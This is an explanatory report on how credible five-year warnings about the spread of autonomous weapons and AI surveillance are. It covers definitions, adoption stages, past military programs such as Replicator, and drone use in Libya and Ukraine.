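# Timelines for the spread of autonomous AI weapons and surveillance: how credible are five-year warnings?

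## What is being predicted: autonomous weapons, AI surveillance and four stages of spread

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. AI surveillance is the automated identification, tracking or analysis of people from images, communications or records. For more than a decade, researchers, campaigners and officials have warned that one or both would be widespread within a few years. Whether such a warning came true depends heavily on how the speaker defined the terms. People have used "autonomous weapon" to describe both naval guns that shoot down missiles on their own and small drones that search a field for soldiers, which arrived decades apart.

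### What makes a weapon autonomous

Most of the debate now borrows the US Defense Department's wording. The department's standing policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. The department first issued the policy in 2012, and Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the newer version kept the old definition but dropped the word "human" before "operator". The wording may change again. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

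The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same sentence. Its longer paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), also explains how such weapons work. A person activates the weapon, which need not use AI. Its sensors then measure heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and the weapon attacks when the readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. A later ICRC position paper (2026) centres on this consequence.

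The ICRC and the Pentagon draw the boundary in different places. The ICRC counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. It also counts sensor-fused munitions (which use sensors to find vehicles as they fall), the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles, and some loitering munitions, which are armed drones that circle an area until they find or receive a target and then destroy themselves in the attack. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines. It also has a separate "semi-autonomous" category for weapons that attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. So if a crew picks out a tank column and drops a sensor-fused munition on it, the weapon is probably autonomous under the ICRC's definition and semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's.

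The Red Cross's scope includes mines, so by its count autonomous weapons were widespread long before anyone worried about AI. A forecast that such weapons will spread could never be wrong if it counted mines, so it makes sense to leave them out. Older defensive systems are harder to exclude because they meet both definitions. But the Red Cross observes that militaries generally use today's autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that a human supervises almost all of them in real time. The warnings are mainly about mobile weapons that look for people or vehicles.

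### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe human control by the person's place in a "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen. A human on the loop watches a weapon that chooses and attacks targets by itself, and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the attack. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis on the law and policy site Just Security, matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons, so a supervised weapon still counts as autonomous. The labels are not used consistently, however. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs US lawmakers, applies "human out of the loop" to all weapons that the directive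 defines as autonomous, including supervised ones.

Most armed drones are remotely piloted, so they are not autonomous weapons. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimate that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. They also count three to six people behind a single first-person-view drone (one that a pilot flies through its camera), including a commander who decides whether to attack. The heavy use of drones in Ukraine is therefore not, by itself, evidence of autonomous weapons.

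Terminal guidance is easy to mistake for autonomy. It is software that steers a munition over the last stretch to its target, which a person may or may not have chosen. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the targets on their screens, according to Just Security, while software on each drone could correct its course after the radio link failed. Those drones were semi-autonomous because people chose the targets. If the software had also chosen which aircraft to hit, they would have been autonomous weapons.

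A targeting support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people who order the strike. The ICRC leaves such tools out of its definition of autonomous weapons. Bondar and Mande would include software once it can select targets and direct an attack without an operator, because they see lethal decisions moving from the drone to the program that commands it. They are probably right about that shift, but it helps to score predictions about targeting support and autonomous weapons separately, because they can come true at different times. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, told journalists in October 2026 that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in war, according to Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026). Targeting support could make that come true even if a person still approved every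 strike and no autonomous weapons were in use.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on the rules for its use as well as its design. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission with an operator only supervising. Yet according to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on each target. An army that owns many such drones could move from semi-autonomous to autonomous use by changing its rules, without buying anything, and outsiders might not notice for some time.

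A strike in July 2026 shows how fine the distinction can be. A Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relayed an investigation by *The New York Times*. Ruberry (2026) used the strongest available label in the title *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a gas station, it flew with no link to the operators, and it failed to clear a building on the way. The article concludes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Under the Pentagon's test, the drone's classification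 depends on its instructions. If the operators meant the tanks at that one station, they had selected the target, and the drone was a semi-autonomous weapon whose guidance failed. If they told it to look for propane tanks in general, it was autonomous. The article's account of the programming suggests the first reading, but its conclusion suggests the second.

### The three parts of AI surveillance

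Identification establishes who someone is. Software converts a face, a voice or a way of walking into a set of numbers and looks for the closest stored match. Live facial recognition compares faces with a watchlist as people pass a camera. Police can also run the comparison afterwards, using a still image from a crime scene. Tracking establishes where someone has been by joining sightings of the same person, car or phone into a route, and it can work without a name. Analysis deals with what people say and do. Software transcribes phone calls, sorts messages by subject, or flags posts or movements in a crowd as suspicious.

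AI surveillance is surveillance in which software does the recognising, following or listening. The term does not cover a guard watching a row of screens.

Surveillance can count as AI surveillance even when a human reviews every result, so its definition is easier to meet than that of autonomous weapons, which excludes systems where a soldier approves every target. A police officer who checks every face match before stopping anyone, for example, is still using AI surveillance. This difference alone is a reason to expect surveillance to spread sooner. A warning that covers both technologies therefore needs a separate score for each.

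### Four stages of spread

"Here", "widespread" and "a reality" can each mean very different things. Dividing the spread of these technologies into four stages, each with a test that an outsider could in principle apply, removes most of the ambiguity.

| Stage | Test for autonomous weapons | Test for AI surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Available | A working system has passed tests or is on sale | A working system has passed tests or is on sale |
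| First used | Someone has used it in combat at least once, even as a trial | Police or an agency have used it on the public at least once, even as a trial |
| Routinely used by one state | One state's ordinary units use it as normal equipment | One state's ordinary police or agencies use it in their normal work |
| Widespread | At least ten states or armed groups use it routinely | At least ten states or armed groups use it routinely |

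The step from first to routine use follows a distinction in the Pentagon's directive, where "fielding" a weapon means putting it into operational use rather than into tests, exercises or experiments. An experiment on a real battlefield therefore counts as first use but not as fielding.

The threshold of ten states, about one in twenty of the United Nations' 193 members, is a choice. With a threshold of three, a technology would count as widespread as soon as a few great powers had it, and with fifty, many weapons that armies everywhere worry about would never qualify. Five or twenty would also be defensible, but would change the date when a technology counts as widespread, so it is important to fix the number before looking at the outcome.

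Suppose an expert predicts on January 1, 2021 that "autonomous weapons will be here within five years", meaning mobile weapons that find and attack people on their own. The deadline is the end of 2025.

If "here" means available, the expert was right. A Ukrainian company had a working system by mid-2024. (Had the expert not specified people, the prediction would have been true before anyone made it: the Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for radar transmitters and destroys them, dates from the early 1990s.)

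If it means first used, the expert was probably right as well. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company, described a 2024 trial in which his drones flew to the front with no video or radio link, set to attack everything they found in one area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says the swarm had ten drones and killed at least two people. The story rests heavily on the manufacturer's word, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still included the caveat "if confirmed" two months after the story appeared. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone may have acted autonomously earlier, in Libya's civil war, but its maker disputes this. If it did, first use came before the prediction.

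The evidence is less clear on routine use by one state. Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated its trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Russia began to deploy a loitering munition called the V2U in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence describes it as autonomous. Bondar and Mande write in one place that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning full autonomy on board the drone itself, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These statements are consistent only if the first uses a stricter definition, which it seems to do. By end-to-end autonomy they mean a drone that also plans its own route, navigates without GPS and chooses how to strike, none of which the Pentagon's definition requires. The V2U may well meet the Pentagon's definition, so the expert may have been right at this stage too,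 though not under the stricter definition.

If "here" means widespread, the prediction failed. The combat cases above involve Ukraine, Russia and a disputed episode in Libya, far fewer than ten countries.

The result also depends on when the prediction is scored. *New Scientist* published its report on June 10, 2026, so anyone who scored the prediction in January 2026 would have had good reason to call first use unproven, and would have had to revise the score five months later. The Zaporizhzhia strike came half a year too late to count in the expert's favor.

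Warnings are often vague about which stage of spread they predict. For instance, the 2015 open letter from AI and robotics researchers described the deployment of autonomous weapons as feasible within years, which is closest to a claim about availability.

### Horizon, base rate and reference class

A prediction's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it names. The invented expert's prediction had a five-year horizon, so an event that happens in year seven counts as a miss. Forecasters learn something quite different from a near miss like this than from an event that never happens.

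A reference class is the set of past cases used for comparison with a new prediction. For a warning about autonomous weapons, it could be earlier warnings about the same weapons, forecasts of military technology in general, or all forecasts of new technology that give a date. The narrowest class most resembles the new case but may contain only a handful of examples, while the broadest contains plenty, many of them about technologies that have little in common with drones.

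The base rate is the share of cases in the reference class in which the predicted event happened on time. If 4 of 20 past predictions came true on time, the base rate is 20 percent, which is a sensible starting estimate for the next prediction before anyone considers its details.

Here, a warning's credibility means the probability a careful person should assign to the event, at a stated stage and by a stated date, after hearing the warning. The speaker's sincerity and qualifications may affect that probability, but they don't define it. Whether anyone should act is a separate question. A homeowner who puts the chance of a fire next year at one in 300 still buys insurance, because the loss would be ruinous and the premium is small. A government, on the other hand, may have no reason to spend money now on an event that is nearly certain, if nothing it could do would change the outcome. A five-year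 warning can therefore be unlikely to come true and still justify preparation. The probability needed to justify it depends on what the preparation costs and how much harm it would prevent.

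## Weapon autonomy in peacetime: early systems and government deadlines

A warning that autonomous weapons will be widespread in five years assumes a speed of adoption. That speed can be compared with past adoption, because armed forces have had weapons that find targets on their own for about eighty years, mostly in periods when no large war forced them to hurry.

### What the early systems chose for themselves

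The oldest case is the homing torpedo, which entered service in wartime. The United States began work on an air-dropped version in December 1941, and aircrews were using it against German submarines by May 1943. Codenamed Fido, it had four underwater microphones and steered towards the side where the propeller noise was louder. Germany fielded its own acoustic torpedo, the Zaunkönig, the same year. The crew was usually aiming at a particular vessel, which makes these weapons closer to terminal guidance than to autonomy. But once in the water, a torpedo followed whichever propeller was loudest, and within weeks of the Zaunkönig's introduction the Allies were towing noisemakers behind their ships to draw it away.

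*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces automatic air defense to the same war. The operating principle has hardly changed since. The Phalanx, for example, is a radar-guided gun that protects ships. Its computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether its path would hit the ship and whether its speed falls within a preset range. If all three conditions hold, the gun can fire. These checks do not establish what the object is. A sailor switches the gun on, watches it and can stop it. The US Navy tested a prototype at sea in 1973 and put the gun into service in 1980.

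Israel's Harpy, a radar-hunting drone from the early 1990s, was a larger step because it attacks. Its crew assigns a search area, and the drone dives into a radar there whose signal matches one on a stored list, so nobody picks the individual target. Israel developed it after its 1982 war in Lebanon, where destroying air defenses had been important.

By 2017 at least 89 countries had automatic air defenses, although that count includes systems that are only semi-automatic. The Harpy, a loitering munition, sold to numerous countries but had few imitators for a long time. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Harpy was still the main loitering munition in operation until about 2015, and counts at least 24 models across 16 countries after that. The paper also states that such munitions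 typically need no human control after launch. Boulanin and Verbruggen, however, found that most of the models then in use had a remote operator. Only four could find, track and attack targets alone, and all four were Israeli. Loitering munitions therefore multiplied after 2015, but autonomous ones did so to a lesser extent.

Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets and missiles fired at a tank, are perhaps the best measure of how fast autonomous weapons spread in peacetime. These systems have to be autonomous because a person has no time to approve each shot. Research goes back to the 1950s, and the first model entered service in 1978. By 2017, SIPRI had identified ten countries that had developed or bought vehicles with them. One was the United States, which had pioneered the technology but had never formally adopted it. Armies were using seven of the 17 models SIPRI surveyed,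 and another six were complete but no military had ever used them. Interest grew when armed groups acquired guided anti-tank missiles, and again after Israel reported far fewer losses of armored vehicles in Gaza in 2014 than in Lebanon in 2006.

### How many systems could choose targets in 2017

SIPRI's database held 381 military systems with at least one autonomous function, 175 of them armed. "Autonomous function" covers a lot of ground here. The most common kind was movement, such as following a route or landing. Software helped with targeting in 154 systems, which break down as follows:

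- 50 gave advice, and a person decided whether to attack.
- 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement.
- 31 gave advice, but public sources did not settle whether they could also attack alone.
- 24 were surveillance systems, almost all unarmed.

Of the armed systems, 28 percent could attack on their own, or 46 percent if all the unclear cases are included. Most of the 49 systems that could do so protected ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles, with a person supervising. The sample overrepresents the largest arms-producing countries and excludes guided missiles and torpedoes, so neither percentage can be applied to the world's arsenals as a whole.

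Weapons that searched for people or vehicles were rare. SIPRI found three models of robotic sentry gun, two of which could only alert an operator. The third, South Korea's Super aEgis II, was originally designed to be able to fire by itself, but prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. The manufacturer added a mode that requires a person to unlock the gun, and said every customer used it. Britain's Brimstone missile came closer to what the warnings describe. An aircraft can fire it into an area where it searches for armored vehicles, using radar images to rule out cars, buses and buildings. SIPRI knew of no other guided munition in service that could do this.

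By 2017, autonomous defensive systems were widespread. At most one or two states routinely used autonomous weapons that hunt vehicles, and none routinely used ones that hunt people.

### Deadlines and results

Governments have also set deadlines, which are easier to check than activists' warnings because officials named a quantity and controlled the funding.

In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started Strategic Computing, a ten-year program to develop machine intelligence for military use, which SIPRI puts at $1 billion. One of its showpieces was an autonomous land vehicle, a robot scout meant to plan a route and cross open country without a driver. In 1987 the test vehicle crossed about 600 meters of rough ground at roughly three kilometers an hour, slower than walking pace. DARPA abandoned the vehicle a few years later and closed the program in 1993, partly because the general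 machine intelligence it had hoped for was still far off.

Congress set a bolder goal in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2001, which called for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The goal was for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", a much less demanding standard than autonomy, but the armed forces still missed it. In 2010 the deep-strike fleet still consisted of bombers with crews, and in 2015 almost every ground combat vehicle had soldiers inside. A less specific prediction of "many more military drones" would have been right, because drones did spread in those years as scouts and as slow strike aircraft over countries with weak air defenses.

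The Army's Future Combat Systems program was supposed to supply many of the unmanned ground vehicles. The Army began full development in 2003 and planned to equip 15 brigades with networked vehicles, drones and robots, with the first brigade ready in about 2010. That date slipped to about 2015, and in 2007 the Army postponed the armed robot. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ended the program in 2009, after the Army had spent close to $20 billion. The United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan at the time, but the enemy's main weapon was the roadside bomb, so the urgent funding went to vehicles that could survive one.

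Replicator's deadline is the most recent to pass. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised cheap autonomous systems at a scale of "multiple thousands" within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025). The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). Maher (2025) reports in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* that a former director nevertheless declared success, citing the hundreds delivered and thousands more that were on contract but not yet delivered. MeriTalk also reports his argument. The program's supporters argue more convincingly that it changed how the Pentagon buys such systems, though the Pentagon had not promised that.

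Official reports were a poor guide to Replicator's progress. A year before the deadline, Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary who had launched the program, said it was on track, according to Responsible Statecraft. The Defense Innovation Unit, which ran Replicator, also still said it was on track when the Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, assessed the program.

A second story in The Washington Times (2025) confirmed that the Pentagon has since moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under Special Operations Command. The group had less than two years to deliver, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by WJBC, a radio station. There is no public final count. The closest figures come from another Pentagon office, which in 2026 supplied US forces in the Middle East with over 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 unmanned vessels, according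 to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). Nearly all of the 25,000 systems in the title are defenses against drones. If the attack drones and vessels count as Replicator's successors, the United States passed a thousand about a year late, in a region where it was by then fighting Iran.

Some programs do finish on time. The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which DARPA began in 2009, is on SIPRI's short list of guided munitions with some freedom to select targets. The Air Force declared it ready on the B-1B bomber in 2018, and the Navy declared it ready on the F/A-18 in 2019, both as planned. The manufacturer had adapted an existing missile, and the first batches were small. Australia's Ghost Shark, an unmanned submarine, may be a second case. Its prototypes arrived on time and on budget within three years, according to Konrad Defense,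 an unsigned commentary site and so a weak source.

| Program | Promised date | Promised quantity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing's land vehicle | About 1993 | A working robot scout | Slow test vehicle; never fielded |
| Fiscal 2001 defense act, aircraft | 2010 | One third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned | Missed; the fleet still had crews |
| Fiscal 2001 defense act, ground vehicles | 2015 | One third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | Missed; almost none |
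| Future Combat Systems | First brigade about 2010, later about 2015 | 15 brigades | Canceled in 2009 |
| Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile | 2018 (bomber), 2019 (Navy jet) | Small first batches | Met |
| Ghost Shark | Three years from the start | Prototypes | Reportedly met |
| Replicator | August 2025 at the latest | "Multiple thousands" | Hundreds |
| Drone Dominance | 2027 | More than 200,000 small drones | Pending; about 30,000 ordered by September 2026 |

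This table does not give a base rate, because famous failures attract attention and a random sample of defense programs would probably look better. Still, the programs that met their deadlines aimed for a few units of one design, while those that missed them aimed for a new kind of machine perception, a large share of a fleet, or thousands of units. Of the four stages, officials sometimes predicted availability correctly but did badly at predicting routine use.

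### Where the years go

Much of the delay comes from how the military develops and buys weapons, not from AI. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018), who worked at the Army Research Laboratory, write that a major US defense program commonly takes about two decades from concept to first operational capability, and that the underlying science can take another ten years or more. The military has to agree on a requirement, choose a design, develop it, test it, set up production and train units, and most of these steps wait for the one before. At that pace, a new program that began when Congress set its goals in 2000 would have reached its first units around 2020, after both deadlines had passed. Kott and Perconti add that fielding often waits for "an actual military necessity". Fido, developed during World War II, took about a year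 and a half. The role of necessity may be their most important point for judging a five-year warning, because a finished technology can sit unused for years and then spread quickly once a war makes it necessary.

Testing is slow because it takes many trials to show that a weapon rarely errs. Suppose an army will tolerate one wrongful attack in every thousand. To be 95 percent confident that a weapon is at least that good, testers need about 3,000 trials without a wrongful attack, because a weapon that errs once in a thousand times would still have about a 5 percent chance (0.999 to the power of 3,000) of passing them all. Results from a desert in clear weather don't carry over to a village in fog, so testers need a new series for each setting. If the software keeps learning after delivery, the tested version is no longer the one in use. Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded that existing test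 methods were inadequate for such systems. In 2017 they thought machine learning was unlikely to enter deployed weapons soon, but it did so within a few years, during the war in Ukraine.

Doctrine, the rules and habits by which forces fight, can stop a weapon even when the engineering is well advanced. The US Air Force worked on LOCAAS, a small loitering munition, from 1990 to 2007 and then dropped it. Cost and technical trouble played a part, but the service was also reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times. Germany and Britain abandoned similar projects. Even when Azerbaijan used the Israeli Harop in combat in 2016, it reportedly kept a person in charge of each attack, although the Harop has a fully autonomous mode.

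Supervising automated weapons also takes training. In 1988 the combat system on the cruiser USS *Vincennes* correctly recorded that an Iranian airliner was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, misread the display and shot down the airliner, killing everyone on board. Commanders know that adding automation without preparing the people who work with it can make results worse.

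Late budgets cause further delays. Congress often fails to pass a defense budget on time and extends the old one through a continuing resolution, under which the Pentagon generally can't start new programs. Fiscal 2025, the second half of Replicator's two years, was the first full year US forces spent under such a resolution, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

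Target recognition is the only cause specific to autonomy. Since the 1970s, recognition software has compared sensor data with stored signatures. This works against a missile in an empty sky, a ship at sea or a radar emitting on a known frequency. On land, trees, wrecks, bad weather and civilian trucks sharply increase false detections. Most systems in SIPRI's survey could recognize only large, well-defined objects such as tanks and aircraft, and the sentry guns that detected people could not tell soldiers from civilians. Improving the software requires many images of each target in many settings. Armies had few such images of human targets, and secrecy kept them from many researchers who could have used them.

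Enemies also adapt to these weapons. A radar crew can switch off its set when a Harpy is near, just as convoys towed noisemakers against the Zaunkönig, and jamming can defeat navigation that depends on GPS. A recognition rate measured on a test range is therefore the best case. Neural networks have greatly improved recognition since 2017, but enemies have as much reason as ever to try to fool them.

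### Does the new money change this?

The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for DAWG for fiscal 2027, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Officials told DefenseScoop (2026) that the request exceeds $70 billion when all drones and counter-drone weapons are counted. UNA-UK, a British campaign group, put the 2019 request for unmanned systems and related technology at $9.39 billion, though the categories are not quite the same.

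Congress may never approve most of this money. Only $1 billion of the DAWG request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by simple majority. Senate appropriators were already doubtful in June (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). In November the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said that the $350 billion bill meant to carry the money was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*). The Senate's draft has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for DAWG (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Defense, 2027*). That would still be more than ten times what the group had in 2026. The Pentagon could find more by buying fewer traditional weapons, an option its technology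 chief, Emil Michael, has raised (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

Most of the $53.6 billion request is also for things other than autonomy. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks it down: $16.9 billion for unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defenses against drones, $13.5 billion for logistics, $4.3 billion for institutions and staff, and $4.5 billion, or about 8 percent, for "collaborative autonomy". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called his request for about $50 billion in reconciliation money a one-time investment. The Senate committee considers this the wrong way to fund drones, because manufacturers expand when they can count on orders every year. It also notes that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation act, the Pentagon had committed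 only half of that money. More money eases the budget problem but doesn't enable the department to spend it quickly.

Cheap drones can now be bought faster than through a traditional program. The Drone Dominance program holds a contest about every six months and orders from the winners. In the first, early in 2026, only 24 percent of the drones reached 10 kilometers. In the second, later that year, all 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometers, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. However, deliveries are well behind the targets. In December 2025 the Army mentioned 340,000 drones over two years, with tens of thousands arriving in 2026, while Harper puts the goal at more than 200,000 by 2027. By mid-June 2026 the department had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more, according to Edwards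 (2026), in *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*.

The Pentagon plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 1, 2027, with new career paths for the people who will use these weapons (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command first needs legislation from Congress. If it works, it could remove the reluctance that helped to end LOCAAS.

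Money helps least with testing and target recognition. In the second contest, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models, or about 80 per model. Even 80 flawless flights would only rule out failure rates above roughly 4 percent, and choosing a target is harder than flying to one that a person has chosen. Once recognition is good enough, though, an army with a large stock of drones could update the drones' software and change its own rules without waiting for another acquisition cycle, as owners of Anduril's Altius could.

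## AI in weapons during the wars of 2020 to 2026

War removed many of the delays that AI weapons had faced in peacetime. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and by 2024 Ukraine was buying thousands of AI-guided drones. By early 2025 Russia was attacking with a drone that probably picks its own targets. The US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026 drew attention to a different technology, AI targeting support. The earliest well-known claim that a machine chose whom to attack comes from Libya, but the evidence for it is weak.

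### Libya and the Kargu-2

In March 2021 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council on the last phase of Libya's civil war. One paragraph of the 548-page report made headlines. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case on the law of war, reprints that paragraph alongside James Vincent's analysis for The Verge.

In spring 2020, forces of the Tripoli government, using Turkish equipment, drove Khalifa Haftar's troops back from the capital. The panel wrote that during the offensive, drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous systems had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish four-rotor drone that dives onto its target. A person can fly it, or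 it can steer itself by machine vision. Its manufacturer, STM, advertised onboard learning algorithms that could deal with vehicles and people.

None of this establishes that a Kargu-2 chose a human target. The panel wrote "or", so a piloted aircraft could have carried out any given attack, and long-range artillery was firing in the same battle. The remark about data links describes how someone had set up the weapon. The panel did not identify an attack in which the link was off, or report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. A later line about "significant casualties" probably refers to destroyed launchers, because the sentence before it is about Pantsir air defense systems, though Vincent took it to mean Haftar's troops.

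The best evidence for autonomy is that the panel described the weapons as having a "fire, forget and find" capability, since "find" implies a search. Kallenborn, one of the experts Vincent interviewed, thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, thought the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but that no outsider knew whether it had. Kallenborn also said this is hard to settle because a Kargu-2 attacking by itself looks exactly like one under manual control. A careful scorer would therefore treat Libya as a possible first use but not count it.

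### Drones by the million

The war in Ukraine has produced far more evidence, but most of it comes from the two armies and their suppliers. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said output was 10 million a year and set a target of 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026).

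The two totals may not cover the same kinds of drone, and Zelensky has an interest in giving a large number, but procurement figures also point to steep growth. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) cites a ministry statement that deliveries were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025. That is a rise of about 270 percent, not 370, and it refers to deliveries rather than production. Long-range drones are a small part of the total. Ukraine makes about 300 a day, or roughly 110,000 a year, and plans to reach 1,000 a day, according to *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (Militarnyi, 2026).

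Estimates of the drones' effect have also risen. In October 2025, Kirichenko (2025) attributed 70 to 80 percent of battlefield casualties to them. Mykhailo Fedorov, whom Zelensky dismissed as defense minister in 2026, told Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that drones caused about 95 percent of Russian casualties along the front. By September, Fedorov was saying that drones made 95 percent of battlefield strikes, according to Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. Strikes and casualties are different measures, and Fedorov had tied his career to drones, so 95 percent is best read as a high estimate.

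People still flew most of the drones in these wars. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. CSIS calls it the first fully unmanned operation, but operators controlled the robots remotely throughout.

### Jamming and terminal guidance

A piloted drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio, and a jammer drowns out both with stronger signals on the same frequencies. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of about 200 to 300 meters, according to CSIS, and use larger sets to disrupt whole areas. Ukraine's jammers frequently interfere with its own drones. Hills and buildings can also cut the radio link, and delays of two to three seconds make it very hard to hit a moving vehicle.

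Terminal guidance defeats the portable jammers because the drone no longer needs the pilot by the time it comes within their 300-meter range. The pilot flies to within sight of the target, selects it on the screen and locks the software onto it. A small computer on the drone then tracks the target through the camera and steers. One Ukrainian module, ZIR, is about the size of a bar of soap and, according to its maker, can lock on from a kilometer away.

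This kind of guidance seems to make drones much more accurate. CSIS reports that it raises the share of successful attacks from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, an army needs on average 1/*p* drones per success, or about eight drones at 12 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent. This fits the report's statement that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine.

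The gain is smaller for highly skilled pilots, who already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. Kirichenko uses that range as the baseline for a rise to around 80 percent, which is closer to a twofold improvement than a fivefold one. These numbers come largely from soldiers and manufacturers, and nobody appears to have run a controlled comparison. A strike also counts as a success if it hits a tank or trench anywhere, even if it misses the weakest point.

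AI guidance was still rare when these estimates appeared. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of that year's output. Zelensky's figure of 10 million does not show what share is AI-enhanced. That share has probably grown since 2024. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, describes both sides as using machine vision at scale by August 2026 to lock onto targets that an operator had chosen.

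Price is unlikely to prevent AI weapons from spreading. The Nvidia minicomputer that Ukrainian investigators have found in several types of Russian weapon costs a few hundred dollars. Soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS, whereas learning to fly by hand takes much longer. For an army short of experienced pilots, the shorter training may be as valuable as the accuracy.

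Armies can counter jamming without making drones autonomous. Both armies also steer drones through fiber-optic cables, which radio jammers cannot affect, and some drones switch frequencies to escape interference. But pilots who use cables still work near the front, where the enemy can find and kill them, and pilots have become prime targets.

### From guidance to target selection

A weapon with terminal guidance needs little new hardware to become autonomous. ZIR's software already recognizes infantry, trucks, tanks and civilian cars. Its maker is working on a version that would search a zone and attack what it finds there without any link to an operator, so nobody would confirm the target. That version could use the same camera and computer.

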